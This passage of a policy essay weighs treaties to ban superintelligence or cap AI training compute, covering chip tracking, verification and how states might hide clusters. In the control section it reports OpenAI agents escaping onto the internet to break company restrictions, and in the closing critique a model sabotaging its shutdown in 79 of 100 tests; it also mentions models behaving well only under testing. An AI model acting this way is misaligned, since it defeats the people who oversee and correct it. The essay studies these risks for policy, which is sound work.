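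That judgment could change. If AI helped one country find another's missile submarines, or if faster missiles left leaders only a minute or two to respond, guaranteed retaliation would become more valuable, much as steerable airships made bombing more attractive after 1899. A joint commitment by all nine nuclear states would not prevent a frightened government from secretly automating its response, but it could still give officials and officers grounds to reject such a system when someone proposes to build it. The states would also give up very little by making the commitment, since seven of them have already endorsed the principle.

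## A ban on superintelligence

Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, does not exist yet. Armed forces use AI to find targets and steer drones, but none depends on superintelligence or has built its plans around it. Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that superintelligence is in the same position as Antarctica in 1959, and that governments should ban it while none of them has anything to lose by doing so.

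Unlike the Antarctic Treaty, a ban on superintelligence would require governments to stop work that companies have already begun. No company was trying to build a missile base in Antarctica when the treaty was signed in 1959. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, describes it as "a superintelligence research company," and its main competitors are working toward similar systems, although none has built one yet.

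### Who wants a ban

The best-known call for a ban is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which appeared in October 2025 and now has more than 71,000 signatures. It calls for a ban that would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, among the signatories. The proposed ban has no end date and would continue until governments agreed to lift it, unlike the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, which lapsed unless they renewed it.

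In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that a superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives, unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until someone uses it. Developers train AI systems on enormous amounts of data instead of writing them line by line, so they don't fully understand what they have made. One careful company cannot solve the problem, because a less careful one could still go ahead. Miotti concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, building superintelligence. Countries in the treaty would police their own companies and use export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against outsiders. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, published in September 2026, Miotti urges governments not to wait for "another warning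 shot".

Legislators in two countries have taken up the idea. On September 8, 2026, the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill drafted by ControlAI. More than 70 members of Parliament then asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it and to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government said the bill was not the right approach. Bills from individual members rarely become law without government support (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*).

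In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill on September 3 that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face 20 years in prison, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office. Pinsent Masons thinks the bill is unlikely to get far because the Trump administration and congressional Republicans want to promote AI.

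World leaders discussed the subject at the UN General Assembly later that month, but few asked for a ban. Anthony Aguirre summarizes the week in a *Statement* (2026) issued by the Future of Life Institute, which he heads. Finland and Norway led 22 countries in declaring that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General Guterres called for "responsible pacing," and President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre wanted governments to halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, above all recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help.

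### Calls to slow down

Many people in the AI industry want it to move more slowly, which is different from wanting it to stop. Policy analysts Fist and Khan report that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier," an open letter from July 2026. The letter asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not name a point at which development should end.

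Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, took up the phrase in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if researchers spent it on safety.

At the end of November, a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, a limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

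On the same day, Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman published a memo that came closer to a ban. They proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). They warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' goals, if it were far beyond human understanding. Like the 2025 statement, their proposal would forbid a step until someone shows that it is safe. The main difference is that the statement requires agreement among scientists and the public, which would be much harder to get than a regulator's approval.

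In arms control terms, Amodei's plan is closer to a limitation treaty than to a pre-emptive ban, because it regulates something companies already do and assumes that they will continue. Miotti wants companies never to reach superintelligence, however slowly they approach it. The two camps can support some of the same laws for a few years, but slowing development would not satisfy someone who thinks superintelligence would be fatal.

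David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and now chairs the president's science council, objects to the companies' requests. According to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Sacks argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier of AI development, so they can agree not to build superintelligence if they don't want it. He said they don't need the government to suspend antitrust law so they can "form a cartel," or an approval process that replaces product liability. He called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

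The charge deserves attention because Anthropic had much to gain from rules that a smaller competitor could not afford to follow. Karpf (2026), who favors regulation, noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* in September that the company asking for a slower race was winning it. But a voluntary agreement would not bind Chinese companies, or an American company that refused to join. Product liability makes companies pay for harm after it happens, so it offers little protection against harm too large for any company to pay for.

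Anthropic's own behavior gives each side some support. In November it adopted a voluntary 14-day wait and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. This shows that a company can slow down without a law, as Sacks said. But 14 days is much less than the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants for everyone, as one would expect from a company worried about its competitors.

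### Would a superintelligence be worth having?

Governments expect military advantages from stronger AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from wide release because it was so good at cyberattacks. Miotti writes that General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency, confirmed that Mythos had broken into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. When Anthropic released a weaker version, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, which suggests that it considers them valuable.

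However, the controls were meant to keep the capability from other countries, whereas a treaty would bind the United States as well. Mythos was also a tool that people could direct, so the episode is little evidence of whether any government would want a machine it could not control.

Supporters of a ban argue that superintelligence would have no military value. Aguirre, who set out a plan for preventing advanced AI in *Chapter 8* (2025) of an earlier essay, writes in the subtitle of a later one that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it." On this view, an army that deployed such a system would hand control of its weapons to something with its own goals. If this is right, a ban would not require any government to give up an advantage, and governments would comply largely out of self-interest.

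The argument assumes that nobody will learn to control superintelligence before someone builds it, and that governments will believe this. Recent evidence on control is worrying but not decisive. In July 2026 more than 1,000 of OpenAI's AI agents got onto the internet by themselves and coordinated to break the company's restrictions, and Sanders's office says OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out. Amodei thinks a more capable group of agents could have caused a catastrophe, but he still believes it is possible to build AI safely. The companies also kept using their agents after such incidents, so a system can be useful to its owner without being fully under control.

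The argument against a ban rests on the assumption that models will stay controllable enough as they improve. That has been roughly true so far, since incidents have caused little damage compared with the models' value. But a system much more capable than its operators could do far more harm in a single failure, and it might hide the kinds of signs that exposed earlier problems.

A small change in a government's confidence that it can control a superintelligence can reverse its decision about building one. To extend the invented example used for Coe and Vaynman's inequality, suppose a superintelligence is worth 40 to an owner who controls it and brings a loss of 400 if control fails. A government that thinks it has a 90 percent chance of keeping control expects to lose by building one (0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 400 = −4), so it would not cheat even if nobody were watching. A government that puts the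 chance at 99 percent expects to gain 35.6, and in the first version of the example a deal would need a detection rate of about 17 percent to deter it.

Governments cannot currently test whether 90 or 99 percent is right. The government most confident that it can control the system is the most likely to build it, and others would suffer if it were wrong. Low military value could therefore protect the ban only if every government able to build the system were pessimistic about control, and stayed pessimistic as its own engineers reported progress.

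Even then, the steps toward superintelligence would still be useful. A model slightly better than Mythos at finding software flaws is useful to an intelligence agency whether or not superintelligence is. Unlike Antarctic research, each useful improvement in AI may also bring what is banned closer, so a government can sincerely oppose superintelligence and still have a reason to fund the next improvement.

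### The money

American officials in 1957 saw little or no economic value in Antarctica, but AI has a great deal. Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI chips, has grown enormously since 2022, mainly by selling chips for data centers, which cloud computing companies are spending heavily to build.

Some of this money is borrowed, and investors have bought shares because they expect large profits from AI. A ban that cut those profits could hurt lenders and pension funds as well as AI companies, and all of them would have reason to lobby against it.

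Large commercial stakes in the seabed did not hurt the seabed treaty, though, because it banned something nobody was selling. A ban on superintelligence might seem to meet the same condition. No customer is paying for superintelligence today, and the 2025 statement leaves room for "innovative AI tools." Companies could in principle keep selling chatbots, coding assistants and medical software, and Nvidia could keep selling the chips that run them.

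But AI products and the banned system come from the same work, whereas drilling for seabed oil brought no company closer to building a nuclear missile launcher. An AI company trains one general model and sells it for many purposes, and the income pays for a more capable successor. Customers buy models partly because they write code well, a skill that also lets a model help build the next one. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that AI models wrote 80 percent of Anthropic's new code in 2026.

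Investors are also paying for what AI may become. Karpf mentions that Anthropic, while preparing to sell shares to the public, boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, although it had just managed two profitable quarters in a row. If that is an annual figure, it is roughly a quarter of what the world produces in a year. A company could not earn that much without replacing or assisting a very large share of human labor. This might not require superintelligence, since a machine that only matched skilled workers could do much of their work. The cost of a ban therefore depends heavily on whether it covers AI at human level or only AI far above it.

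Investors have so far tolerated a modest delay. Parekh, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its waiting period. But this was only one morning's trading, and a six-week delay leaves expected profits almost intact, so the rise does not show that investors would accept a permanent ban.

### Capable states and companies

The United States and China lead in AI, as two countries led in Antarctica in 1958. Few other countries could catch up in AI quickly. Miotti points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and that one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines TSMC needs. This should make a ban easier to negotiate, because few countries would have to join and some of them control supplies that the others cannot easily replace.

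Private companies do most of the work on advanced AI, however. In September the four biggest AI labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). A government that signed a ban would have to impose it on companies like these. That is easier in one way than controlling a rival state, since a government can inspect, fine or close a company on its own territory. But it also gives the companies a large say in what their governments will sign.

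The number of states with advanced AI could grow fast because the leaders are only a short time ahead. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are usually some months behind the best closed models, and many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. A country that downloads one gets an advanced system without training it, and nobody can take it back. Training a more powerful successor still takes a very large number of chips, so most of these countries could use advanced AI but could not be the first to build superintelligence.

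Because their lead is short, American companies might also fear that waiting 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes, would let Chinese companies that did not wait overtake them. The fear is somewhat exaggerated, because the wait would restrict only the use of a new model in building the next, and the leading companies have stronger models that they have not released. Still, it explains why many Americans who want to slow down also want to keep advanced chips away from China. Amodei recommends both export controls and talks with Beijing.

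The United States had to include the Soviet Union in the Antarctic Treaty because only force could have removed the Soviets from the continent. American officials have more hope of holding China back in AI because they can restrict its access to chips, which makes a joint ban less attractive to them. The talks between Trump and Xi in November 2026 produced no agreement on superintelligence.

Some governments might refuse to join whatever the terms. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, accepts that a reckless state might go ahead even if most others understood the danger, and says the treaty would need strict enforcement. An Antarctic ban could have survived a minor violation, such as a small country hiding a rifle range, but if supporters are right about superintelligence, a single successful breach would defeat their ban.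 Every capable state would therefore have to comply for as long as the ban lasted. Miotti thinks the period when only a few states are capable is ending, because better algorithms and more efficient chips could eventually bring superintelligence within reach of small groups.

### Where superintelligence begins

The hardest question is what a treaty would forbid. It is easy to tell whether a ship has crossed 60 degrees south, the boundary of the Antarctic Treaty area. Superintelligence has no comparably clear boundary, and even its opponents define it in very different ways.

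| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence |
|---|---|
| **Public statement, 2025** | AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| **British bill, 2026** | AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralize or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services or police |
| **American bill, 2026** | AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity |

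*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill from Sanders and Casar, has the definition with the lowest threshold. Today's best models arguably meet it already, since they equal or beat most people at programming, mathematics and many kinds of office work. The bill would have the new agency supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence," which suggests that its sponsors allow for the possibility that some already exists. A treaty with this definition would be a disarmament treaty, because companies and perhaps armed forces would have to give up systems they use now.

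The public statement sets a much higher threshold, but nobody could apply that threshold in time. Models improve unevenly. One may prove a famous theorem and fail at a task a child can do, so it could be dangerous long before it outperformed all humans at essentially everything. Developers also learn what a model can do mainly by testing it after training it. If the tests showed that a model met the threshold, the banned system would already exist.

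The British definition is based on danger rather than intelligence, which better fits the purpose of the ban. But inspectors cannot safely run a direct test of whether a system could overpower the army, and a capable system might behave well during a test. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* deals with this by also restricting what it calls precursors. Ministers would have to monitor computing power. Developers would have to take precautions against improving certain skills that a system can use largely without human direction, including hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and designing weapons. Automated AI research would itself be a crime, punishable by up to life in prison. The ban on superintelligence would apply to the state as well as private companies, so the armed forces could not build one either.

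This solves part of the problem by moving the boundary to things that exist and can be measured, but it also makes the ban much broader. General models tend to get better at many skills together, and a company that improves a coding assistant will often make it better at finding security flaws. Under the draft, a court would presume that any material improvement in a listed skill carries a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. Few developers could train a stronger general model without worrying about prosecution. Supporters may welcome that, but it means asking governments to restrict most progress at the frontier and give up the commercial and military benefits.

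The rule on automated research has the same problem. It covers AI systems that shape the aims, designs or methods of research unless a person has approved these before each important stage. An engineer who approves whatever a model suggests would satisfy the wording, much as a leader could approve a nuclear launch on a machine's advice. If courts required closer supervision, the rule would affect work that the companies do every day.

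Firms are meanwhile still moving toward superintelligence, however it is defined. *Meta's AI Chief Says Superintelligence Is Arriving* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, wrote in November 2026 that the hardest part of building systems smarter than humans was probably already done. Wang has an interest in saying so, and nobody can check the claim without agreeing on what superintelligence is. But if the claim is even roughly correct, superintelligence is less like Antarctica in 1959 than like military aircraft in 1907, when the leading air powers refused to renew their ban.

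## Limits on large-scale AI training

Some proposals would cap training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, because engineers can estimate it, while nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. The chips that do this arithmetic need buildings, electricity and cooling, so outsiders would have more to observe under a cap on training than under a rule about the software in a drone or a launch system.

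### From the chip factory to the training run

The AI chip supply chain begins with a few companies. Besides TSMC and ASML, *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, the three companies that make the fast memory AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think governments could track every new AI chip from the factory onward or, if tracking failed, stop production. China is building its own supply chain, but they think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is infeasible for now.

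Chip sales leave records, and the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Finding where the chips are is harder. Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house just 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites.

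Large data centers are easy to detect. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, the usual unit of comparison, draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers or large chillers stand out on such a small building. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Electricity records help identify the larger sites, but a paper mill or cryptocurrency mine can also draw a steady 10 megawatts.

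A training run is almost invisible from outside the data center. Companies use the same chips to train models and to run them for customers. With 2025 methods, training needed much more data traffic between chips than running models did, but an inspector has to be inside the building to measure it.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The most complete proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about superintelligence. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a treaty article by article. The United States and China would run it together, each with a veto, and a technical body would handle daily work. The rules for a new model depend on its training compute:

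- **Up to 10²² FLOP:** no oversight.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** the developer reports the run in advance and hands over its code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run, which may use only methods on an official list.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** prohibited.

A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that already exist.

These limits are well below the scale at which companies were already training models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. The cap would therefore restrict an existing practice rather than pre-empt a new one. Scher and colleagues compare it to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped warships they already had. But AI companies could keep running their existing models, so they would mainly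 give up future ones.

The draft would enforce the cap by controlling chips. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to declare it and keep it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Private owners could keep ownership of their chips and use them remotely if necessary. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. If inspectors could not determine what a cluster was doing, its operator would have to switch it off.

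The draft also restricts research that would make general models more capable or cheaper to train, help developers spread training over unmonitored sites, or improve AI chips. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea." To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, and that only hundreds are critical.

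Enforcement starts with sanctions and can escalate to cyberattacks or military strikes on data centers, including those of countries outside the agreement. Members promise not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. Neither the Antarctic Treaty nor the Seabed Treaty contains anything like this. Relying on the members' promise would be dangerous, because a nuclear power whose data center had just been bombed might not keep it.

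The draft's inspection rules are also a problem, and they are weakest where the two main rivals, the United States and China, would most want to check on each other. A member can ask for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, but both countries must agree to it, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. No government can do that in Antarctica. A refusal would look suspicious, however, and both countries would still have their intelligence agencies.

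### How many chips would cross the line

The time a cluster needs to reach a limit is the limit divided by the cluster's speed:

time = limit ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that speeds up training. Scher and colleagues assume that a training run achieves half of this, which they call realistic but optimistic. At about 10¹⁵ useful operations per second per chip, a cluster of 1,000 would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. With 16-bit numbers, it would take about twice as long. Newer chips are faster, and the draft counts each as the equivalent number of H100s.

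Other proposals set the limit much higher. Koopmanschap and Barten list two, by Aguirre and by Miotti's group, that would prohibit training only above 10²⁷ FLOP. The table applies the same assumptions to both limits.

| H100s or equivalent | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP | What shows outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| **100,000** | 3 hours | 4 months | Very large site with heavy power lines |
| **10,000** | 28 hours | 3 years | Cooling towers or large chillers |
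| **1,000** | 12 days | 32 years | Chillers like a hospital's |
| **100** | 4 months | 320 years | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| **16** | 2 years | 2,000 years | Nothing distinctive |

Reaching the higher limit in a useful time requires an enormous site, which satellites can find. A cluster that looks like part of a hospital can reach the lower limit in under two weeks. But the higher limit would allow models trained with hundreds of times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, and nobody can tell in advance whether such a model would be dangerous.

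The lower limit is less fragile than it looks because it has a safety margin. With 2025 methods, a secret run that just crossed 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model no better than some that anyone can already download. A cheater would have to go far beyond the limit to gain an important lead, and 1,000 chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. American officials reasoned similarly that on the seabed they needed to detect only a force large enough to matter. The margin would disappear if training methods improved much.

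### What inspectors could check

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine how states could check the use of chips they know about. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues judged that states could not yet verify rules on data-center computation, but could after about five years of serious effort. Their assumptions were deliberately pessimistic, for example that developers could spread training over many sites with little loss. Even after five years, they expected only limited verification of AI weapons. Their plan includes installing monitoring hardware in data centers and building a shared data center that both sides trust, where computers could check a program without revealing it to the other side.

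Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance:

1. security features built into the chips
2. devices that intercept data passing between chips
3. sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use
4. programs for whistleblowers
5. interviews with staff
6. ordinary intelligence work

States could use the last three fairly soon, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The first three need more research, and until that is done a cheater could probably get around them.

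The basic method for checking a known data center is to audit its records. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) suggests that operators log what their chips do, and that inspectors rerun some of the work on hardware both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the operator must commit to its records before inspectors choose a random sample, so it cannot change incriminating records afterward. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without trusting the chips inside, but it does not cover undeclared clusters.

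Scher and colleagues nevertheless think their agreement would work if governments adopted it now. They can be more optimistic than Harack and colleagues because their agreement would allow foreign inspectors into data centers and require any chips the inspectors could not check to be switched off. Harack and colleagues wanted a system that armies and intelligence agencies could accept while using AI for secret work. Existing methods might therefore be adequate if governments are frightened enough to tolerate shutdowns, but probably not if they only want to be careful.

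The draft's low limit is also harder to verify than a limit on the training Baker and colleagues studied, which uses thousands of chips for several months. A developer with 1,000 chips can exceed the draft's limit in 12 days.

### Chips that nobody declares

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls. Governments could find most sites with 10,000 or more H100s if no one deliberately concealed them, but with concealment they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

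Enough chips to fill such a site may already be unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers had brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025. A cluster of 10,000 H100s in one building, one percent of the higher estimate, could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in little more than a day.

Under Coe and Vaynman's inequality, a hidden stock of existing chips can greatly raise the detection rate needed to deter cheating. Suppose a cheater who must first obtain chips and build a site in secret has a 5 percent chance of success in each period. In the earlier invented example, a detection rate of about 5 percent would be enough to deter it. If a hidden stock of chips raises the chance of success to 20 percent, the required detection rate is about 63 percent.

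One reply is that the problem should shrink with time. AI chips usually last only a few years, and a cheater could not replace them if inspectors tracked all new production. A secret site also needs technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk, and the draft offers whistleblowers asylum. These are good reasons to expect that a large project would eventually be discovered, but they apply less to a small one in a country where informing on the government is very dangerous.

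Some people have suggested that a state could hide its chips under the sea. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but repairs would not. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Workers fix many common faults by hand.

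Satellites probably could not detect the heat of the undersea site once it was running. A listening device would have to come within about 5 to 20 kilometers to detect it, which would probably put the device inside the other country's territorial sea. Construction would be easier to notice, because only perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables. Teague and colleagues conclude that a cheater would do better with a mine or an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors would find such buildings harder to monitor, because there are far more of them than cable ships.

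### Many sites and better methods

A developer could also divide a large training run among many small clusters. The draft counts chips that work together as one cluster even if they are far apart, but inspectors would have to discover that the chips were connected. The draft therefore keeps the allowance for undeclared chips small and prohibits research on training methods designed to evade monitoring. If such methods improve anyway, searching for large buildings will become less useful and governments will have to account for individual chips.

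More efficient algorithms are a greater threat to any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over six years 10²⁴ FLOP would be enough to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of about seven on its own.

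Governments could keep lowering the limit, but eventually they would have to monitor home computers, so the draft also limits research. These limits are the hardest part of the draft to verify, because a new algorithm may begin as a few pages of notes and a small experiment needs few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that a check on monitored chips cannot rule out progress in small secret data centers. The draft's list of approved methods helps a little, because an unfamiliar technique in a declared run would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research, but a careful cheater would use the technique only on hidden chips.

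Models can also improve after their main training. The draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training is meant to prevent this, but the allowance for small clusters weakens it. On the assumptions used above, 16 undeclared H100s would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 73 days. Someone could therefore download a powerful open-weight model and exceed the limit in a few months on chips they did not have to declare.

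Better instructions or more time to work on a problem can improve a model's results without further training. Scher and colleagues thought this was tolerable because, in August 2025, running existing models did not obviously help much in building superintelligence. That assumption is out of date now that AI writes most of the new code at a leading company. An agreement signed today would have to require monitoring of what models do as well as how companies train them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be more intrusive and are unsure how difficult it would be.

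### Compared with Antarctica and the seabed

Large data centers are probably easier to find than seabed installations would have been, and inspectors could learn more inside them than in an Antarctic station. They could count the chips, measure the chips' power use and repeat some of the calculations. The difficulty is that the same equipment serves permitted and forbidden purposes, which is similar to the problem Admiral Burke raised about airfields.

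The duty to declare chips partly solves this. Under the draft, a large undeclared cluster is a violation whatever its use, like an unannounced military unit in Antarctica, so an inspector who finds one does not have to prove that it was used for training. Small clusters would still be hard to find. Other navies would probably have noticed a missile base on the seabed, which is comparable to a hidden site with 100,000 chips, but not a nuclear mine, which is comparable to a cluster of 100.

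Inspection would also put many more of the host's secrets at risk than it did in Antarctica, where the stations held few. Data centers hold customers' data, military work and models worth billions of dollars. Weak verification would be riskier than on the seabed, because a country could gain much more by cheating on AI limits.

### The case against any agreement

Dodge and Hochberg reject AI arms control altogether, mainly for political reasons. They argue that American courts would make companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They also think China is behind in the best models and the hardware to run them, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They cite German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations during the Cold War as precedents.

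They add that arms control was designed for counting weapons, whereas AI is a general capability. The same model can write a legal brief and then a fraudulent email campaign, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. According to a footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, based on a conversation with one of the authors. The section also compares AI treaties to Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" program, which shared civilian nuclear technology that sometimes helped weapons programs.

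Their alternative is for the United States to move as fast as possible and deny rivals chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people. They cite estimates that the West's control over these supplies will last another five to ten years.

Dodge and Hochberg's strongest argument is the one about unequal compliance, especially against limits on research, which an open society would find hard to break in secret. In their Versailles example, as they say, other governments knew about the German violations but lacked the will to respond, so the example does not show that verification fails. Their point about legal briefs and fraudulent emails applies better to rules on how people use a model than to a cap on training, which inspectors would enforce by counting chips and operations.

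The alternative depends on controlling the same chips. Dodge and Hochberg describe an alleged smuggling scheme in Singapore and Chinese organizations that sought access to restricted chips through cloud services. If governments cannot stop such evasion, it will undermine export controls as well as a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that imperfect export controls still slow a rival, while a treaty that can be evaded holds back only the side that obeys it. This is a real advantage, but the argument assumes that getting to more powerful AI first is safe. They also report a test in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had not been told to allow it. They conclude that controlling the spread of such systems is extremely important, but do not explain how moving faster would keep America's own systems under control.

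### How an agreement would end

A cap on AI training would probably be temporary, because most of its supporters want the benefits of better AI once it is safe. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None set conditions for ending the whole agreement once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly covered countries that want to leave early.

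Each way of ending an AI agreement has drawbacks. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but companies could spend the last months preparing to race, and the date might arrive before AI was safe. A council of experts could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might not accept its judgment. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for resuming development. States could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Postponing the hardest question, what those conditions should be, is reasonable if researchers will know more by then, but governments would have to sign without knowing the conditions.

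Scher and colleagues would instead keep their agreement in force indefinitely. They suggest governments might lift the restrictions once researchers had a years-long record of solving AI safety problems.

The two proposals differ most on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest-built leading data center so far took about that long. A member could then respond in time if a country outside the agreement began building one. Scher and colleagues require a year's notice, during which the departing country must give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable.

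A state that left the Seabed Treaty, which requires three months' notice, would still have to develop and install its weapons. A country that left an AI agreement with 100,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in three hours and 10²⁷ in four months. The fate of the chips therefore matters more than the length of the notice, and a great power that had decided to leave would have little reason to surrender them. Scher and colleagues mention a possible remedy, in which the United States and China would install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips. The switches would make withdrawal much less dangerous, but each country would give its main rival a way to cripple its AI industry in a crisis.
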